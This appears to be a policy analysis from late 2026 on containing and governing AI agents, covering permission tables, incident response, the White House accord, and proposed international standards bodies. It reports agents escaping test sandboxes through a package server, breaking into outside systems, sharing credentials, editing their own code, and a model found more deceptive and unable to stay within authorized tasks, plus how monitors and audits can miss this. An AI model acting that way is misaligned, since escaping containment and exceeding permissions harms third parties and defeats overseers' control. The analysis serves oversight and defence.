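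The agencies recommend starting agents on lower-risk tasks and giving them more autonomy only as security controls mature, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. In practice, an agent that only reads public pages might need little more than a list of approved sites and a record of its activity. One that edits the organization's files would also need narrow permissions and backups. If an agent can spend money or contact outsiders, a person should approve those actions first. If nobody can predict what an agent might do with a network connection, an air gap is still the safest choice.

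### Limits the agent cannot change

An organization can write a limit into the agent's instructions or build it into the systems around the agent. Only a limit built into those systems holds when the model does not follow its instructions.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study of self-spreading malicious software, shows why a built-in limit also has to be outside the agent's control. The researchers ran their agent inside virtual machines and saw it modify its own code several times after failed attempts. They concluded that no protection inside the virtual machine could count as a security boundary, because the agent controlled everything there. They therefore enforced the limits from the host computer and its supporting services. The host blocked outgoing traffic by default, and the agent could download only software that the researchers had stored in advance. Another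 service prevented anyone from accidentally running the agent outside the sandbox, and a watchdog program repaired the containment rules if something disrupted them.

That setup suits a dangerous experiment, but most office agents need more access. The same principle still works for an agent with an internet connection. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends a filter outside the computers the agent controls that allows traffic only to approved destinations. It also recommends giving agents fake credentials unless they need working ones, and keeping the logs and the off switch on accounts the agent can't reach. Servers that supply software packages should count as security boundaries too. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped through its package server.

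### Who decides and who approves

The five agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions count as high-impact. If the agent decided and misjudged an action as harmless, it would also skip the approval meant to catch that mistake.

Human approval works less well when people must give it constantly. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The declining attention is the bigger problem, because a dangerous request may arrive after many routine ones. Designers should therefore reserve approval for the few actions that could do real harm and use fixed limits for the rest.

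### An example: a purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture maker wants an agent to compare the prices of timber and screws online and prepare orders. The company might start with the permissions below. They are an example based on the agencies' advice, not the Canadian institute's own list.

| Action | Permission at the start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' public pages | Yes, on approved sites and at a limited rate | The task requires it, and a misread price does little harm |
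| Read the company's stock list | Yes, without the ability to edit it | The agent needs the figures but has no reason to change them |
| Log in to a supplier's site | Yes, with its own account, which can view prices but not buy | Staff can trace what the agent did and cancel its access |
| Prepare an order | Yes, as a draft | Staff can correct or delete a draft |
| Place an order | Only after a buyer approves it | An order spends money and commits the company |
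| Post messages, open accounts or submit other forms | No | These actions affect outsiders, and the task doesn't require them |
| Change its own permissions or logs | Never | The other limits depend on this one |

Giving the agent its own account follows the agencies' advice that each agent should have a verified identity and credentials that expire quickly. If the agent used an employee's login, it could do everything that employee could, and the supplier's records would not show which of them had acted.

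Any action missing from the table is forbidden. Anthropic took the opposite approach with the agent that sent Philadelphia's police a false tip. It prohibited several actions but forgot to prohibit submitting forms. A list of permitted actions can also have gaps, but a gap usually means the agent fails to do something useful.

After several months of accurate drafts, the company could let the agent place small repeat orders with existing suppliers, up to a monthly limit. The drafts would provide evidence of how the agent handles those orders, and the limit would cap the loss if that evidence proved misleading. The drafts would provide much less evidence of how the agent would negotiate with a new supplier, so the company should wait before allowing that.

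### What happens when an agent crosses a limit

The most detailed official advice on this comes from the United States. In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though the agencies note that it may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

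The practices cover five stages of an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Suppose the furniture maker's agent finds an employee's password in an old file and uses it to open an account with a new supplier. The company should already have decided who can stop the agent, and its monitor should notice the unfamiliar login. Staff then stop the agent and save the records of what it did. They would also cancel the password and close the account. Before restarting the agent, they check and strengthen the containment, which here means finding out why the agent could read that file. Finally, they tell the supplier, notify the government and publicly share what they learned, though for a single unwanted account a company would probably tell only the supplier.

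The recovery stage addresses the mistake OpenAI made in July, when it resumed testing and its agents were back on the internet within a day.

The US agencies also define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise "explicit or implicit" limits set by its operator. Including implicit limits is sensible, because no operator can list everything an agent shouldn't do. But the definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. If hidden instructions in a supplier's web page tricked a company's agent into revealing the company's prices, that would not be a control incident, although the company would need many of the same safeguards against it.

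### The letter's rule and the problem of prediction

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* bases what a connected model may do on how well people can predict its behavior. Grading by risk usually leads to similar decisions, but it also accounts for how bad a failure would be. The furniture maker may be quite unsure which pages its agent will read, and can still let it read them because little can go wrong. It may be fairly confident that the agent will order the right timber, and still require approval because a wrong order is expensive. The letter's rule helps less directly with these two decisions because it doesn't distinguish small security failures from large ones. Its advantage is that it makes an organization justify its confidence in the agent, which someone filling in a risk form could easily overlook.

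That confidence is hard to gain through testing. If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 100. For an agent that handles 50 tasks a day, a rate just under that would still mean one failure roughly every two days. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even large samples can miss rare failures. Someone who checked 10,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had nearly a two-in-three chance of missing all six break-ins the company first found.

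These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use and that runs don't affect one another. OpenAI's agents broke the second assumption when they began sharing messages and credentials. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* therefore recommends a monitor that looks across runs for agents that share information or converge on the same outside target.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help with prediction, but the same paper cautions that this reasoning is incomplete and may not reflect what drives the model. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

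*Containment Verification* (2026), from researchers at the company Enclave Intelligence and Stony Brook University, proposes a way to depend less on prediction. An agent's commands pass through ordinary software before they affect anything, and engineers can analyze that software mathematically even if they can't analyze the model. The researchers want to prove that the software enforces its safety rules for every output the model could produce, however clever or badly aligned the model is. For the purchasing agent, engineers might prove that no order goes out without a buyer's approval.

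Such a proof depends on all of the agent's effects passing through the verified software, so a forgotten connection elsewhere would undermine the guarantee. Somebody also has to write the right rules. A proof that the agent contacts only approved suppliers would not stop it from sending one of them a false complaint. Formal proof is therefore best suited to limits that engineers can state exactly, such as spending caps. Keeping messages honest and orders sensible still depends on the model's behavior and on the people who check it.

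### Legal force, outside testing and evidence

The Canadian guidance is a set of recommendations that organizations can ignore. The institute describes its work as research, joint testing with other countries and advice, but does not mention enforcement. A government department or large customer could still require its suppliers by contract to follow the guidance.

The playbook lets organizations adapt it to their own level of risk, which also leaves them to judge that risk themselves. A company in a hurry to launch an agent has a reason to call it low-risk, and staff who missed a flaw while building the agent may miss it again when assessing it. An outside tester could have checked the connections that Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed were closed, but companies don't have to hire one or publish the findings if the guidance only makes recommendations.

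The guidance is also too new for anyone to know whether organizations that follow it have fewer or less serious incidents. Testers could get early evidence on whether its technical limits hold by building environments to its specifications and having capable agents look for ways out under supervision. Such tests would reveal much less about whether a busy company keeps those limits in place after a year of employees asking for exceptions.

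## The White House accord and whether voluntary commitments suffice

Like the Canadian guidance, the main US response to the summer's breaches, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, so no law or regulator can enforce it. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, two weeks before the scientists published their letter.

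### What the companies promised

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes much of its text. The signatories start from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

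The companies also committed to four layers of controls and audits, and to regular meetings with one another, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no dates, but in early December the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

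| Commitment | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
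| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Meetings between signatories | Establish standards and best practices for AI safety | None |

A company can meet all the December deadlines by appointing people and announcing a plan. The January standards matter more, but they are internal, so each company apparently writes its own.

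Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, wrongly names Sam Altman, its chief executive, as the signatory. Stan lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

### Containment, testing and incident reports

On containment, the companies promised to prevent their models from gaining unintended access to computer systems. The accord specifies this result but no method for achieving it, such as a sandbox or an air gap. Taken literally, the promise is more demanding than the scientists' default, because a company that air-gapped a model would still break the promise if the model got out. But no developer can guarantee that its models will never gain unintended access. Auditors will need something more specific to check, which the roadmaps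 due in December might provide.

The companies agreed to monitor models "during training and deployment". That phrase doesn't clearly cover tests, when most of the summer's breaches happened, although the promise about hacking isn't limited to those two stages. The accord also has no rules for tests, such as when testers may switch off safeguards or connect an agent to the internet.

The accord also doesn't require a company to report incidents to the victim, the government or the public, only to its own board committee. If a signatory's agent broke into another company, the signatory could inform its directors, fix the fault and comply with the accord without disclosing the break-in publicly. The scientists' letter says that incidents "must be reported" to an international body.

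The auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Such an audit can catch mistakes in carrying out a plan, but not necessarily flaws in the plan itself. Anthropic and Irregular intended their test environments to be offline, and an auditor who checked the connection would have found it open. But an auditor would pass a company that ran tests the way AISI did in July, because AISI's testers gave the agents internet access on purpose. An auditor might also have missed that OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitor on the ExploitGym tests, if the company had never planned to use it there.

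### What happens if a company breaks its promise

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Other laws still apply, so a company that lied to investors about an audit could be sued, but the accord gives nobody a legal way to force an audit.

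The government could still apply informal pressure. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Within a week he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is unclear whether the task force replaced the proposed board.

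The task force got the companies to agree to dates, which the accord had lacked. It is less clear whether it would confront a company that missed one. Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The Straits Times also notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That is a reason not to rely on the administration alone to hold OpenAI to the accord, though it doesn't show that the donation influenced the agreement.

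Congress could eventually require the measures, and the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn them into laws or regulations later. Until then, a company that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation.

### Who argues that promises are not enough

Reuters reported that the scientists believe voluntary commitments are not enough, but the letter contains no such statement. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, does make that argument. Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director of US law and policy, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a government able to respond.

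The signatories and their allies disagree on how much the accord achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The case against relying on promises has three main premises: competition rewards companies that cut corners, outsiders can't check whether companies comply, and companies can withdraw their promises. The events of 2026 support some of these premises more than others.

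### Does competition reward cutting corners?

The economic argument is that a developer pays for all of its caution but bears only part of the harm from a breach. Suppose an extra month of containment work would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales but prevent a breach that would cost it $20 million and outsiders $80 million. The work is worth doing overall because it prevents $100 million of harm for $50 million. But the developer saves a net $30 million by skipping it, and a careful developer would also lose customers if its rivals skipped the work.

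Hugging Face bore the cost of cleaning up after a test it had no part in, but OpenAI also suffered significant losses, including weeks of paused training. Companies that expect similar losses from a breach have a selfish reason to prevent the next one.

Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That fits the premise, but Basu doesn't say why they dismissed the warnings, and they may have thought the warnings were wrong. The financial stakes were high. Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

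The best counterexample also comes from OpenAI, which held back a model although no law required it to. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. The latter is the sort of behavior that had led to the Hugging Face breach.

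OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have lost only weeks of sales. That month it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Altman had also said that OpenAI would delay its public share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

These decisions came after two months of bad publicity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. Competition can reward caution when customers and investors pay attention to safety, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that competition always defeats caution. But it suggests that a company's caution depends partly on outside attention, which may fade.

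### Can outsiders check compliance?

The research group METR had unusually good access when it examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. On 20 October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

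METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review shows that outsiders can check a company's claims if the company lets them. The public can't do this from published documents alone, since a careful reader of Anthropic's public report would have formed too favorable a view of its monitoring. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR material that made it look worse, but a company with more to hide could have refused, and METR could not have forced it to cooperate.

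Under the accord, every signatory will at least need an outside auditor or evaluator. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the companies did not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the omissions she describes are real.

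One of Desai's examples is a firm that evaluates controls it helped design. This could easily happen in AI testing, where few firms have the necessary skills. If a developer hired the company that builds its test environments to also audit them, the auditor would have to report its own mistakes. Desai also warns that if an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, customers may mistake a favorable report for approval of the whole system. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties, and state in their reports what they left out.

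The accord doesn't require publication of the auditor's findings either, so customers may never see the report they are supposed to trust. A separate government testing scheme has the same weakness. In August, the White House showed companies a draft of a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders would therefore not know the criteria for passing.

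Access can also depend on politics. Reuters reports that, until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked US developers from giving AISI early access to models for safety testing.

This premise has the strongest support of the three. Good outside checks happened in 2026, but companies or governments decided who could make them and what the public could learn from them.

### Can companies withdraw their promises?

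Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have applied even if competitors carried on.

The decision proves the simplest version of the premise, because no outside party could hold Anthropic to its earlier policy. It also supports the argument about competition, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals without making the world much safer. More than 1,100 AI company staff made a similar argument in July, when they asked the US government to support an international effort.

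Anthropic drew public criticism for breaking the promise. In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. But this criticism came nine months after the decision and did not restore the commitment.

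The February decision is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic will keep its promises on containment, because containment is much less burdensome than halting development. The company has since tightened its rules for outside testers and now runs all its internal evaluations offline. The accord contains no promise to pause development, so it does not replace the one Anthropic dropped.

A company can also weaken a promise without formally withdrawing it. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites an August *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. About a week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its most serious rating, in one of its models.

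Bilge writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, and OpenAI may have given the same work to other staff. Even so, the report shows how much a written policy depends on the people who carry it out. The accord sets a deadline for an internal safety team, which could help, but it doesn't specify the team's size or powers, or whether the company may later disband it.

### How much did companies disclose voluntarily?

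Defenders of self-regulation can point out that the public learned about many of the 2026 breaches from the companies responsible. Anthropic, for example, searched its own test runs without a legal order and published even the breach that its first search had missed.

The other companies' records are more mixed. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had made it public. Of the eight breaches in Irregular's test environments, only Anthropic's four were clearly disclosed voluntarily, since the press helped reveal Google's and Meta's.

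This supports Arnold's view that voluntary reporting is insufficient, at least if the aim is a complete record, but it doesn't show that a legal duty to report would have produced one. Google and Meta would have had to report what they knew, but Anthropic could not have reported its January breach before finding it in August. Companies that must report what they find may also search less thoroughly, unless the law requires them to search.

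### Can voluntary rules change faster than law?

AI companies acted faster than Congress in 2026. Anthropic published new testing practices a month after its first disclosure and extended its internet cut-off to all internal evaluations less than six weeks later. OpenAI had announced new network controls and monitoring rules by late August. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill has no force until it passes.

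Detailed laws can also require the wrong thing. If Congress had passed a law in the spring banning direct internet connections from test environments, OpenAI's sandbox would have complied, because the agents inside got out through a package server. Engineers could close that route as soon as they learned about it from the breach, whereas Congress would have had to amend the law.

But the companies can loosen their own rules as quickly as they tighten them, and they moved much more slowly when acting together. The accord's signatories gave themselves four months from signing, until the end of January, to put minimum internal standards in place, while the scientists wanted high-assurance containment immediately. Speed is a good reason to keep technical details out of legislation, but a much weaker reason to let companies decide whether to hire an auditor or report a breach, because those duties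 would not need rewriting every time an agent found a new way to escape containment.

### The antitrust question

The accord commits competitors to meet regularly and agree on standards, which carries a legal risk. Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. Companies that agree to delay their strongest models could look like a cartel even if their motive is safety.

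On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this theory. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The suit came 11 days before the accord, so it did not challenge the accord. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

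Altman's position is easier to defend for containment than for a slowdown. Companies that share a method for isolating test machines, or warn one another about a flaw in a package server, don't reduce what customers can buy. An agreement to keep cyber-capable models off the market until they meet a joint standard would come closer to what the subscribers complained about. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could explain which kinds of cooperation are safe without giving the companies general permission to coordinate.

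Antitrust concerns, which are sometimes raised about joint safety measures, are a bigger problem for voluntary agreements than for legislation. If a statute required every developer to isolate its tests, each could comply without making an agreement with its rivals.

Some of the companies had proposed a larger role for government before the breaches became public. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared plans from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a model's deployment, while Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. It is easier for a company to support such a regime in principle than to accept a decision against its own product, but Anthropic's proposal is still hard to reconcile with the view that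 companies' promises are enough.

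## The proposed international body for containment standards

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* proposes an international body to write containment standards, which each company writes for itself under the White House accord. The body would standardize best practices and keep a record of containment failures. Its standards would cover alignment, as well as containment methods that give a model more access than an air gap does.

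That mandate does not cover air gaps themselves, perhaps because the scientists think engineers already know how to disconnect a machine. The omission looks like a mistake, because Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI all wrongly believed their test environments were isolated. A standard procedure for checking that an environment is disconnected would be much easier to write than a standard for safe internet access, and could have prevented all eight breaches in Irregular's environments.

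### Membership, money and powers

The scientists want the founders to consult governments and a wide range of AI and security experts, but they don't say who the body's members would be. A body of governments would need a treaty or at least a political agreement, which takes time. Companies could set up their own body within weeks, but they would then be writing rules for themselves.

The letter doesn't mention funding either. The body would need a lot of money to compete with AI developers for engineers, and the developers are the obvious source. But if it depended on their fees, it might hesitate to adopt standards they found expensive.

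The body would "record and track" failures, but the letter gives it no right to inspect anything. Unless members granted that right, it would know only what developers chose to reveal about their sandboxes. The letter also mentions no penalty for ignoring a standard or failing to report an incident.

With these limits, the body would have much less power than the "international AI regulator" in the headline of an article on the letter by BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. If the body had published a standard in the spring that allowed package servers in test environments to hold only stored copies and barred them from connecting to the internet, OpenAI's setup would have violated it. A regulator could have ordered the company to stop testing, but the proposed body could only have pointed out the violation.

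Voluntary standards can still gain force when others adopt them. A government can write a standard into law or its purchasing contracts, and an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that ignores it. Courts can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, which would strengthen a negligence claim by a victim such as Hugging Face. The body's influence would depend heavily on whether governments and customers adopted its standards.

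### The Solomon, Amodei and Hassabis proposals

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was promoting an international body before the scientists published their letter. BetaKit reports that his "technology stability board" would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and include a way to report incidents. By 22 September, Solomon had discussed a safety organization with his foreign counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has also promoted the board abroad (Global News, 2026, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

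The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 governments created that board by enlarging an existing forum in April 2009, about seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and its members, including the United States and China, carry them out through their own financial authorities. An AI board on the same pattern could start without a treaty. But the financial board could rely on existing bank regulators, and few countries have an equivalent for AI.

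In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for a national regulator with stronger powers, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favoritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights, hire people to attack their defenses, and promptly report serious incidents.

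Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers an organization closer to the industry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their strongest models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, whatever its country of origin, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

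In July, Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The idea gained some support in mid-September, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is unclear whether that body had started work by December.

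| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would do | Could it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter | Not specified | Write standards and record failures | No |
| Solomon | An international board; details unclear | Regulate testing, evaluation and release | Unclear |
| Amodei | The US government, with approved testers | Require tests for four kinds of risk | Yes |
| Hassabis | A mostly industry-funded US body under federal oversight | Test the strongest models before release | Not at first |

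Amodei and Hassabis both focus on a model's release, but the summer's breaches happened during tests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that was never meant for release, so a reviewer who saw models only in the 30 days before launch would not have examined it. Amodei's rules on security and incident reporting would partly fill this gap. The scientists' body would have much less power than his regulator, but its standards would apply to a developer's tests and internal use from the beginning.

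### Government institutes and standards organizations

Governments already have a network of AI institutes that could do some of the technical work. Its ten founding members, which first met in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests, including tests of AI agents.

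Several members have also had problems with containment or written about it. AISI had to rebuild its testing arrangements after July, and Canada's institute has published guidance on agents. But the network cannot compel a company to do anything, and China was not among its founders. Its members also run tests themselves, so they would be writing rules for their own laboratories as well as for companies.

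The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. The national standards bodies of the United States and China both take part. In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organization should manage its use of AI. Outside auditors can certify companies against it.

That standard requires a company to identify its risks and deal with them, but it doesn't specify how to isolate a test machine, so a certified company could have connected its package server to the internet as OpenAI did. A new ISO standard also typically takes about three years. ISO charges for most of its standards, which fits poorly with the scientists' wish for standards "for the public good". A sensible approach would be for a small expert body to publish free technical rules quickly and for ISO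 to adopt the ones that last.

### How aviation standards work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, is the closest precedent for a body that sets standards without enforcing them itself. Fifty-two countries signed its founding treaty in Chicago in December 1944. A provisional organization began work in 1945, and the permanent one followed in April 1947.

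ICAO's council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. A country that can't or won't comply must tell ICAO how its rules differ, so that other governments know. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. The pressure to comply comes from other countries, which control their own airspace and can refuse to recognize a foreign aircraft's safety certificate if the rules behind it fall below ICAO's minimum.

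The United States uses this leverage openly. In May 2021, the FAA found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until September 2023. The airlines lost business through no fault of their own because their government's oversight was weak, so Mexico had a strong reason to improve it.

A government could use market access in a similar way for AI, as Hassabis proposes. But unlike an airliner, which needs permission to land in another country, an escaped agent can reach a foreign server without permission. Denying the developer market access would punish it after a breach but would not keep the agent out. The threat would also do little to deter a developer that never planned to sell the model.

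Speed is another difference. ICAO takes about two years to turn a proposal into an adopted standard. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold in that time. A containment standard that took as long to adopt might describe a sandbox that was adequate only for models no longer in use.

ICAO also had no regular programme of mandatory safety audits until 1999, more than half a century after its founding. An AI body could therefore be useful before it had inspectors. But aviation authorities had aircraft they could examine and crashes that nobody could hide, whereas two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions.

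### How nuclear inspections work

People who want stronger international control of AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it was founded in July 1957. Most of its legal power over countries without nuclear weapons came later, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

Under that treaty, those countries must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify the declarations. Inspectors visit the facilities, compare the material with the accounts, and install cameras and seals. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Countries accept this partly for assurance about their neighbours and partly for access to civilian nuclear technology.

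The IAEA's separate role in nuclear safety resembles the scientists' proposal much more closely. The agency publishes safety standards for reactors, but most countries are free to decide how far to follow them. After the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe in 1986, governments negotiated a Convention on Nuclear Safety that requires members to report on their reactors and answer questions from other members. The convention has no inspectors or sanctions, and governments still did not give an international agency control over reactor safety.

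The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on inspection. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it. But someone can copy model weights in minutes, and a sandbox closed during an inspection can be open an hour later.

Computer chips are a better equivalent of uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. It would ban training above a set amount of computation and keep any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in monitored facilities. These checks could show whether a developer was training a forbidden model. But OpenAI's chips would have looked much the same whether or not the package server had an internet connection, so inspectors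 would learn little about containment from counting chips. They would also need access to network settings and test records, which developers guard closely.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from the full inspections it requires of its other members. The five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors. An AI agreement with a similar exemption for the leading countries would miss most of the developers whose models can do serious damage.

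### Would the United States and China join?

Neither government has committed to such a body. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider one that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and neither did Britain or France. A body that began with only the signatories would therefore not include the home governments of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google or AISI.

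The US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI that week (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). In August, Trump's adviser David Sacks had argued that an AI agency would make models wait in long queues for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). The first part of that objection doesn't apply to the scientists' body, which would have no role in approving models and so would create no queue. The second part depends on China staying out, which is a reason to find out whether China would join.

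The administration has also intervened more than its public statements suggest. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks led officials to improvise regulation twice over the summer, first of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then of GPT-5.6. An administration willing to delay a release might accept written standards that made its decisions more predictable, but allowing foreign influence over those standards would be a much bigger step.

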